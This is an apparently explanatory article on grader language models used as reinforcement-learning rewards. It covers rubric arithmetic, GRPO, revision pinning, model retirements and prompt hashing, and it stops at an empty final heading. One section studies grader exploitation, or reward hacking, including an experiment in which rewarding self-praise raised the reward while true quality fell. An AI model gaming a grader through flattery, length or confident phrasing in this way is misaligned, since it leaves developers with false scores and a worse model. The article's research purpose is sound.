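# Using a grader language model as a reward signal: revision pinning, prompt hashing and grader exploitation

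## How a grader model's score becomes a training reward

A grader, which many papers call a judge or a verifier, is a language model that scores another language model's output. In reinforcement learning, a model learns through trial and feedback instead of being shown the right answer. The grader's score can serve as the reward, which is the number the training algorithm is designed to increase. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The grader scores the response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts.

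*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea of letting one model supply another's feedback to Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a model compared responses using written principles, and its comparisons replaced human ones. Mu and colleagues showed in 2024 that written rules could contribute directly to the reward.

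### Checkers, reward models and graders

When a program can do the job, it is preferable to a grader model. A rule-based checker compares a final answer with the known one, or runs a piece of code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost, and that a developer can work out in advance what it will reward. The guide recommends making a task checkable by program if at all possible. However, programs can't check much of what people want from language models, such as medical advice or a well-judged essay.

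Even in mathematics, checking programs reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they also rejected about 14% of the correct answers because the model had written them in an equivalent form, such as 90° where the answer key had 0.5π, or 180 minutes where it had 3 hours. The share of wrongly rejected answers grew as the models producing them got stronger. Huang and colleagues then had a small grader re-examine the answers the program had rejected. A policy trained on the combined verdicts averaged 57.3 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training with the program alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong grader matters most where answers are hard to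 verify, and much less on competition problems whose answers are plain numbers.

This flexibility can also make a grader too lenient. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several checkers with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a grader. The strictest program rejected a correct function because the policy had put a box around it. The grader accepted that answer, but it also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

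A second alternative to the grader is the scalar reward model, the standard tool of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers build one. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. If the two responses get scores r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the human choices.

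A scalar reward model's standard of quality is stored in its parameters, so changing it takes new preference data and another round of training. Much of a prompted grader's standard is in the text of its instructions, so a developer can change it in a minute, or change it by accident. Developers can also train graders to grade better, but a trained grader still outputs text that ends in a verdict.

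*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing scalar reward models with a grader guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. DeepSeek kept programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and used the grader for the rest. It says it switched because the grader can reason before it scores and needs far fewer human annotations. Better accuracy is not the obvious reason, since Lambert notes that graders have tended to trail trained reward models on the benchmarks for comparing them.

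### One response, from sampling to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes its grading prompts in full, so readers can follow a response through the system. One of the training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood).

First, the policy, an open seven-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B, generates a response to a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random using probabilities it computes, so repeated attempts at the same question differ. Gunjal and colleagues generated sixteen responses to every question.

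Each response then goes into a fixed grading prompt template, which has slots for the question, the response and the rubric, each enclosed in its own pair of tags. An instruction above the template tells the grader that it is an expert evaluator and should rate the response from 1 to 10 by how well it satisfies the rubric. It also tells the grader to begin its reply with a short structured record containing one integer, named "rating".

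The grader, in this case OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, takes all of this as input and generates a verdict. It is also a language model, so it generates the verdict token by token, and depending on its settings, the same response may get a 7 on one call and a 6 on the next.

Ordinary code, called a parser, then extracts the number and discards the rest. A final rule converts the number into a reward between 0 and 1, and the developer has to choose that rule. A rating of 7 becomes 0.70 if the developer divides by ten, or 0.67 if the developer rescales the ratings so that 1 maps to 0 and 10 maps to 1.

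Parsers also need a rule for invalid verdicts. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a hosted training service that the company is now withdrawing, gives one. The grader returns its reasoning steps and a "result". The service clips any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit and converts anything that isn't a number to 0. A good response with a garbled verdict therefore receives the same reward as a terrible one, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish them. The grader configuration is everything on this path that can alter the score, from the model version to the parser.

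### References, rubrics and pairs

In the simplest arrangement, the grader compares the response with a reference answer, a known good answer to the same question, and scores how well the two agree. The score may be a yes or no, or allow partial credit. In a sample prompt from OpenAI's documentation, an exact match scores 1, a similar meaning scores 0.5 and anything else scores 0. This method suits questions with one right answer that people can phrase in many ways, but it suits open-ended work less well because an excellent response may look nothing like the reference.

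Rubric grading splits quality into separate criteria with weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a common version of the arithmetic. The grader returns true or false for each criterion, the weights of the true ones are added up, and the sum is divided by the total of all the positive weights:

reward = (sum of the weights of criteria marked true) / (sum of the positive weights)

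The bicarbonate question came with a seven-item rubric. Suppose a response correctly calculates 780 mEq (milliequivalents) and recommends giving the whole amount. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | True of this response? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | No |
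| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, before noting the adjusted dose | 3 | Arguable |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | Yes |
| Pitfall: fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes |

The reward is 12/22, or 0.55, if a lenient grader passes the fourth item, and 9/22, or 0.41, if a strict one fails it because the response never adjusts the dose. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with fixed weights for each category (1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones) and turned pitfalls into positive statements worth 0.9. With those weights, the lenient reward is 0.51 and the strict one 0.38. On any of these scales, a response that recommends five times the reference dose still earns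 a good part of the marks, because in a weighted sum the points for tidy working can offset a dangerous conclusion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, as in the walk-through above, and this did somewhat better than the fixed sum. Compared with a grader that saw neither rubric nor reference, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy adapting to its grader, because the same gpt-4o-mini supplied the training reward and scored the test. This is much less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, where answers are checked against a key. Reference answers also helped. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, policies reached 23.9% with a bare rating, 31.7% with a reference answer and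 35.9% with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a drawback of rubrics, which is that the reward comes to depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies them.

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert reprints an influential prompt for this, which Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 for evaluating chatbots. It instructs the grader to write a short explanation and then a letter for the winner or a tie. It also includes instructions to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, because such things influence graders.

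Pairwise systems must convert preferences into numbers. *AudioRSI* (2026), a system for training models that reason about sound, compares each response with every other response to the same question, counts 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and takes the average. A response with five wins, one tie and one loss against seven rivals gets 5.5/7, or 0.79. The method needs many comparisons, 28 for a group of eight responses. The two scores from each comparison always add up to 1, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the policy is. A chart of average reward, which most developers look at first, therefore can't show whether the policy is improving.

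### GRPO and the KL penalty

The reward still has to change the policy. The usual algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained an additional large model to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforced whatever beat the prediction. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest. The result for response i is its advantage:

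Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If eight responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The advantages are −1.5 for the worst response, −0.5 for each of the next three, 0 for the two at the mean, +1 for the seventh and +2 for the best. The algorithm makes every token of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change is proportional to the advantage, with a cap on how far a single update can go, so the two responses with an advantage of 0 have no effect.

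Now suppose the response with 0.9 was as poor as the worst one and deserved 0.2, but the grader overrated it because it opened with a confident phrase. With correct rewards, its advantage would have been about −1.4, and the algorithm would have pushed the policy away from it. Instead it gets +2, the largest advantage in the group. The error also reduces the advantage of the best of the other responses from about +1.9 to +1, and that of the two with 0.5 from a small positive value to zero.

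Some differences between graders don't affect the advantages in this formula. If a grader scores all eight responses too high by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change them either, so the choice between 0.70 and 0.67 for a rating of 7 is harmless here, though it does alter the average reward on the developer's chart. GRPO is affected when a grader treats responses to the same prompt unequally.

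*OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantages depend on which convention a programmer uses for the standard deviation. In course documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a group with four correct and four wrong answers has a standard deviation of 0.53. Dividing by eight instead of seven when calculating it gives 0.50, which changes the advantages from about ±0.94 to ±1. If all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

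Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies the remaining differences between rewards. When a grader accepts only one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6, which is part of why hard prompts favour exploits. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division for this reason, but it may learn less from hard prompts on which a single response succeeded without an exploit.

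Most versions of the algorithm can include a brake, the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In this setting it is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy. The algorithm multiplies this by a coefficient β and subtracts it:

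objective = reward − β × KL

With β at 0.04, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes a penalty of 0.04 × ln 10, or about 0.09. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath*, which used a β of 0.04 and 64 responses per question, instead puts a closely related estimate into the training objective so that it doesn't interfere with the advantages. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models now switch the penalty off. The penalty is crude because it is just as large for a change that improves the policy as for an equally large change that makes it worse.

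### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants. Noise is the part of the score that varies by chance from one call to the next. Bias is the systematic part of the error, such as extra marks for length, flattery or a particular layout. Splitting the score this way is a simplification, since a real grader has many overlapping biases, and nobody can compute the split for an ordinary training run because there is no formula for true quality. But it explains why the two kinds of error affect training differently. Noise can ruin the advantages in a single group of eight, but it favours a given habit in one group and punishes it in another, so most of it cancels over thousands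 of groups. Bias doesn't cancel, because it always pushes in the same direction. If the grader reliably adds a little for self-praise, responses with self-praise score slightly higher in group after group, and the policy drifts towards them.

Wang and colleagues showed this by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a rubric grader, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected that a response praised itself. Without the bonus, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus, the score fell below its starting point to 36.1, even as the reward kept rising. Such a large, clean bonus is easier to learn than most natural biases, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but not how often it occurs.

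Grader exploitation occurs when the policy raises the grader's score without doing the task better. OpenAI calls it grader hacking, and it is one form of what is more widely called reward hacking. The policy need not intend this, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Wang and colleagues define it strictly, as a period in which average bias rises while average true quality stays level or falls. In real runs, quality can also rise slightly while bias supplies most of the gain in score, and it seems reasonable to count the part due to bias as exploitation too.

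A score can also change when the policy has not, because the bias and noise in the sum depend on the grader's configuration. If a developer replaces the grader model, rewords an instruction or alters the parser, the same response may get a different score. The bicarbonate answer, for example, fell from 0.55 to 0.41 when a stricter grader scored it. A developer who later tries to repeat the run with the altered grader will be training towards a different target, usually without any warning.

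When the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the policy may have improved, it may have learned the grader's bias, or someone may have changed the grader. Some systems are designed so that the policy and grader change together. In *AudioRSI* the policy grades its own responses, and in *DeepSeek-V4* the policy acts as the grader while training improves it at both tasks, so the grading standard changes with every update. With a separate grader, the developer can rule out a changed grader by holding its configuration fixed, but the policy then faces the same biases at every step of the run.

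## Pinning the grader model's revision

The grader model is the first thing to pin, which means naming one exact version of it and refusing to run with any other. Programmers routinely pin software libraries, and they can keep an old version for as long as they like. Programmers can do the same with an open grader model by downloading its files, but a hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and developers can only send it requests.

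### Commit hashes and branch names

Developers publish most open models on Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, which is a folder of files with a history. Each time the publisher changes something, Git, the program that keeps the history, records the state of the whole folder as a commit. Git labels the commit with a commit hash, 40 letters and digits computed from the contents, so changing even one character in one file produces a different hash. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are too large for Git to handle well, so Git stores a fingerprint computed from each weight file instead of the file itself. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, which changes the commit hash.

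A branch name such as "main" is a label for the newest commit, and it moves whenever the publisher adds one. Loading software normally fetches "main" unless the developer specifies another revision. Suppose a team starts a training run on Monday with the grader's name but no revision, and the publisher corrects a file on Tuesday. If the run crashes and the team restarts it on a new machine on Wednesday, that machine downloads the corrected version, but the log shows the same model name for both halves of the run. Giving the commit hash as the revision prevents this. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), which describes bad habits in programs that call language models, lists the unpinned model as one of them and recommends saving the exact identifier with the other details of each run.

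A hash identifies files but doesn't keep them available. The publisher can delete the repository or rewrite its history, so a careful team also stores its own copy. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that the copy is the right one, wherever it came from.

### What a weights hash leaves out

A fingerprint of the weight files alone omits several things that can change a score, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the chat template, which joins the instructions and the response into one text with markers showing where each begins. If the publisher edits either of them, the same weights receive different input. Both are usually in the model's repository, so a commit hash covers them. But developers often load the tokenizer with a separate command, and if that command doesn't specify a revision, it fetches the newest tokenizer even when the weights are older. Serving software,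 which runs the model and answers requests, may also let a developer replace the template.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so it may grade a borderline response differently. Published quantized weights have their own repository and hash. If the serving software instead rounds the weights as it loads the model, the files on disk and their hash stay the same, so the developer has to record the quantization method separately.

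A new release of the serving software can change its arithmetic or default settings, so developers usually pin that software too, by packaging it in a container image, a software bundle with its own hash. A full record for an open grader includes the commit hashes of the model and tokenizer, the chat template, the quantization method and the container image. Even then, repeated calls can give slightly different scores for numerical reasons.

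### Snapshots and aliases

A developer using a hosted model can identify it only by name. OpenAI's gpt-4o is an alias, which the company can point to a newer version at any time, while gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot, a version with a date in its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind chat-latest on November 24, 2026, and that it will keep doing so regularly. A training run that used chat-latest as its grader across that date would have used two different models to grade outputs.

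An undated model name can be an alias or a fixed version. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 is an alias for the snapshot claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but Claude Opus 4.6 and every later model appear only under undated names. The developer has to check the provider's documentation to find out whether such a name is fixed.

Even a fixed model name guarantees less than a commit hash, because the developer can't inspect the model behind it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change their software or hardware to improve performance, or modify the model itself, and that users have no practical way to verify that a version-pinned service hasn't changed. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a provider could quietly serve a quantized or fine-tuned variant to cut costs. *The Model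 You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and found none that let an outsider trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system that users reach.

Missing documentation is not evidence that anything changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) comes closer, with an exploratory trial suggesting that a hosted model's behaviour can drift without a formal version change. How often providers alter a dated snapshot is unknown, and a developer who uses one as a grader is trusting the provider not to have changed it.

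### OpenAI's nine graders

OpenAI's hosted training service enforces pinning by accepting only nine models as graders, all of them dated snapshots rather than aliases. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a very similar service that permits only two models, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and o3-mini-2025-01-31.

The snapshot name doesn't describe the whole grader. OpenAI's service also sets the verdict's format, and the developer's configuration has no version number for that part of the request. OpenAI specifies Python graders more exactly. A Python grader's configuration names a dated software image, and the documentation lists the exact version of every package in it.

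OpenAI is retiring all of this. The October shutdowns in the table below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and OpenAI announced the later dates in November.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| October 23, 2026 | The permitted snapshots of o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano |
| November 30, 2026 | The evaluation product and its graders |
| December 11, 2026 | The permitted snapshot of o3 |
| January 6, 2027 | New fine-tuning jobs, for the last customers who can still start them |
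| January 14, 2027 | The permitted snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each |

OpenAI will shut down the last permitted graders on January 14, so a customer who starts a training job in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use them. OpenAI announced the shutdowns three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. GPT-4o mini, which graded the medical responses in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is one of the models being shut down, so other researchers won't be able to recreate that reward through OpenAI's standard service after that date. The company says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

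OpenAI recommends the same replacement, gpt-6-luna, for all four of the January models. If two runs used different graders from this group and both followed the recommendation, they would end up with the same grader, and neither would be graded by its original standard. The recommendations also change over time. For o3, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol in the summer and gpt-6.1-sol by November.

### A grader withdrawn in the middle of a study

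In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders score 977 student essays in Portuguese and then 1,400 in English. All twelve ran on Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many companies. Because several of the model names were aliases, Sunkavalli added a check in which every grader was to score the same twelve essays on three occasions during data collection. The graders were to run at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. A change in those scores would suggest that the provider had changed the grader.

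The check instead showed a complete loss of access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The provider had restricted it as a "legacy" model between the Portuguese and English essays, and the service refused all twelve test requests. Sunkavalli kept the Portuguese scores, got no usable English ones and didn't substitute another model, because the preregistered plan ruled that out. One stray request succeeded 95 seconds after the first refusal, while the restriction was still spreading through the system.

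AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models of that age. A legacy model has at least six months left before shutdown, but new customers can't use it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. The price may also rise after the first three months. A researcher who pauses for a few weeks to analyse the first half of a study could therefore lose access before running the second half, months ahead of the published shutdown date. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the legacy period at either six months or 45 days for models launched since September 7, 2026.

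OpenAI and Anthropic use "legacy" in a milder sense, for a model that no longer receives updates and may be retired later. Retirement dates also differ by platform. Anthropic ended access to Claude Sonnet 4 on its own service on June 15, 2026, while AWS continued to serve active users until October 14. A developer therefore has to record the platform along with the snapshot name and follow that platform's timetable.

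### Notice periods and silent failures

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice before shutting down previews. Google can move these dates, and it postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026.

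On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a grader model can be replaced without anyone noticing. According to a log kept by the monitoring site Intertwinesys, Azure planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. Microsoft's hosted graders run without a customer deployment, so the upgrades may not affect them. But if a team had set up its own grader on such a deployment, its grading standard could have changed partway through a run. AWS never migrates customers automatically, and requests to a retired model fail. That is much better for a training reward, because the developer can see the failure.

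Even so, developers often react late. Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved programs off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Moving off that service required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead. People who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs, so a late change doesn't always mean the program had broken.

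In 14 of 180 confirmed cases, the feature failed silently. Some programs caught the error and showed an apologetic chat message or returned an empty result, and one for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Training code can hide a failure in the same way if it gives a default score of 0 whenever the grader fails to answer. The policy then learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every call fails. The effect could be worse while a restriction is still spreading, because some responses in a group would get real scores and others would get 0 by chance. Training code that pins its grader should stop the run when the grader is missing.

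Pinning can itself cause an outage. In 6 of 118 cases, the developers had pinned a dated snapshot for reproducibility, and its retirement broke the program. That is a fair objection to pinning in an application that people use every day, where a slightly different model is usually better than none. The objection is much weaker for a grader, because an alias that switched to another model would have kept the run going with a different reward.

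### What a researcher can run again later

Retirement affects open models too when a company hosts them. Three more of Sunkavalli's twelve graders are now on AWS's retirement list: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta has published the weights of the two Llama models, so researchers can still run them after AWS stops serving them on March 30, 2027. The scores might not match Sunkavalli's exactly, because the study measured each model together with AWS's serving system and couldn't separate the two. To reproduce a reward years later, a researcher needs to have run a downloaded copy from the beginning and saved the software used to run it.

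Once a hosted snapshot is gone, only the saved record remains. Sunkavalli saved every request and response and released the graders' scores, so others can recheck the analysis even for the model that is no longer available. Saved scores are less useful in reinforcement learning. They let an outsider audit an old run, but they can't replace the grader in a new one, because the policy will produce outputs the old grader never scored.

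Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. That would restore a lost grader only if Anthropic also restored the way it served the model.

Open-weight graders also have drawbacks. A 70-billion-weight grader at 16 bits needs more memory than a single 80 GB graphics processor has, and the best grader for a hard task may be available only as a hosted model. A developer can reasonably choose a hosted grader for a product that needs to be good this year. An open grader seems safer for a published result that others should be able to repeat, unless it is clearly worse at the task.

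### A proposal to audit hosted models

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that the machine-learning conference should require a drift audit for any paper whose main claims depend substantially on a hosted model. Authors would submit a small set of probes for behaviour that should stay constant, such as the format of an answer or the refusal of a certain request, along with a script for rerunning the probes and a machine-readable record of where the results came from. The paper also proposes that providers version their models' behaviour and publish machine-readable changelogs. It predicts that results will then replicate more reliably, and that researchers will find the cause faster when a result fails to replicate.

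An obvious objection to the audit is the extra work, though the position paper describes it as lightweight. The fees, at least, seem trivial, judging by Sunkavalli's study, which made 110,571 calls for about $460. At roughly 0.4 cents per call, scoring 20 essays three times would cost about 25 cents. The larger burden is people's time. *Test Before You Deploy*, which proposes a similar check for companies that build on hosted models, lists several open problems for developers: designing good tests, allowing for answers that vary from one call to the next, deciding how large a change matters and working out what caused it. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, would put more of the burden on providers, who could disclose every change and let users see the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens.

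A more serious weakness for a grader is that the probes may test the wrong thing. All twelve of Sunkavalli's graders returned correctly formatted verdicts every time, yet moving from one version to the next shifted the average score by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A probe that checked only the format would have missed every shift. An audit should therefore include responses with known scores, which the developer can grade again and compare. The developer also has to run the audit before the model is shut down, because afterwards the script will return only an error.

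## Hashing the grading prompt and settings

Even when the model's revision is pinned, the grading prompt, the settings and the parser can still change. Developers can detect such changes with a hash function, a program that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint called a digest. If they store a digest with every reward, anyone can later check whether two rewards came from the same instructions.

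### What a matching digest proves

The usual choice is SHA-256, defined in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government specification. It processes a text in 512-bit blocks, mixing each into a running value. The final value is the digest, 256 bits that programmers write as 64 letters and digits. Like a commit hash, the digest depends only on the content. With 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, two different prompts won't share one by accident. NIST also considers it infeasible to deliberately construct two prompts with the same digest, or to recover a text from its digest.

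Matching digests show that two texts are identical, but a mismatch shows only that something changed, since a stray space alters the digest as thoroughly as a new rubric does. Developers also have to save the text, because they can't recover it from the digest. But they can use the digest to check a reconstruction. In *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of systems in which several language models work together, researchers rebuilt old prompts from recovered templates and got the same SHA-256 digests they had originally stored. They hadn't archived the source code for every run, so they couldn't identify a single commit that specified all the runs.

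Identical text doesn't guarantee identical scores. *Reward Engine* (2026) verified the digests of work that AI agents had saved earlier, then used a grader to score the work on October 6, 2026. The paper warns that grading later adds variation from the grader and its environment, which the digests can't rule out.

A matching digest is not evidence that the prompt is good. In *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how rewording affects graders, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe withdrawing an earlier version of their work. One of its faults was an instruction template that reversed the meaning of the answers, and that template would have produced a matching digest on every run.

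### How much a small edit matters

Yuchen Zhu wrote *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* for the 2026 workshop *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Zhu saved a fixed set of model outputs and had three grader models, each from a different provider, score them out of 10 on five criteria. Each grader scored eight outputs from each of the other two providers, which made six sets in total. One criterion was whether the output had three required sections, and Zhu called a zero on it a hard break.

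Zhu first varied the prompt for the models writing the outputs. When it only implied the required format instead of stating it, hard breaks rose from 8 of 48 outputs to 34, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. Those outputs really were different. Zhu then left the outputs alone and changed the grader's prompt. ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of the instructions:

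| Grader prompt | Hard breaks | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

If these eight outputs had been a GRPO group, the policy would have learned nothing from them under v0 or v2, because each version gave all eight the same score. The example shows that a prompt edit can move scores this far, but one grader and eight outputs are too few to show how far edits usually move them. Zhu recommends pinning the grader prompt and never averaging scores across its versions.

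Two larger studies better show the effect of ordinary rewording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade with an original prompt and four paraphrases of it, across 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. The paper gives the average across paraphrases as 0.40 in its table but 0.24 in its text. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

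Some of that drop may reflect real differences in meaning. For example, one prompt has the grader judge whether a response is understandable, while its paraphrase has it judge whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend, which is a stricter standard. No wording was consistently better. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best paraphrase's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. An edit can therefore change many individual verdicts with almost no change in overall accuracy.

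Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from the grader's own inconsistency. They had 25 graders grade 880 items, each twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, graders judged whether a statement was "factually correct" under one wording and whether it was "accurate" under the other. The researchers then measured how much less each grader agreed with itself across wordings than when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but by only 6 points on yes-or-no factual questions and 3 to 5 points when graders chose between two texts. The drops for those choices weren't clearly above the study's 2-point threshold once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Prompts for graders that output ratings therefore seem to need the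 most protection from casual editing.

Repeating each call doesn't remove a grader's sensitivity to how the prompt is written. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials of each, and the majority verdict still changed on several questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) holds that a reliable grader should tolerate typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. The prompt's digest changes in both cases, so a developer has to rescore some responses to find out whether an edit was harmless.

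### What goes into the fingerprint

A digest of the instructions alone misses many ways to change a score. A full fingerprint covers everything in this table.

| Component | Example of a change that can alter scores |
|---|---|
| Model revision | A new snapshot or quantization method |
| System and user templates | One word in the instructions |
| Rubric and reference answers | A new weight for one criterion |
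| Few-shot examples (sample gradings in the prompt) | The same examples in another order |
| Chat template | Turning the grader's reasoning mode on |
| Preparation of the response | Cutting long responses at a different length |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, token limit or number of votes |
| Output schema (the required format of the verdict) | Asking for a score without an explanation |
| Parser and fallback rule | Turning an unreadable verdict into 0 |
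| Score range | Clipping scores at 0 instead of −1 |
| Formula for the reward | Adding a length penalty |

Developers can easily overlook how their code prepares the response for the grader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of predicting exploits before training, the graders see only the last boxed answer in a response, or its last 1,000 characters if it has no box. The researchers used the same configuration in their tests and in training, so the error rates they measured apply to the reward the policy later received. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Haosen Wang cut solutions off at 1,500 characters. Changing either limit would change the text the grader sees without changing the template.

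In a pilot for *JudgeSense*, one wrong decoding setting made a grader disagree with itself so often that the effect of rewording the prompt disappeared, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake. A fingerprint wouldn't have flagged the setting, because it was wrong from the start, but the researchers could have checked it in the saved configuration. The output schema matters too. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, reports that a change of prompt or response format changed the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 as a grader by about 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same guidance made GPT-5 and Gemini noticeably worse.

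The formula can contain much of the grading standard. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), the grader judges each criterion three times and the majority verdict counts. In validation, the formula subtracts 0.0147 from the score for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. In training, only the penalty applies. A 1,000-character answer therefore gets a bonus of 0.029 in validation and nothing in training, although the grader reads the same template in both. Wang's formula contains two constants fitted to each grader before training, so anyone repeating the work also needs those numbers.

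OpenAI's hosted service lets developers write such a formula themselves. One example in its documentation checks a name and an email address and averages the two scores. A response with a 0.9 match on the name and the wrong email address gets 0.45, but it would get 0 if the formula multiplied the scores instead.

### Templates and rendered prompts

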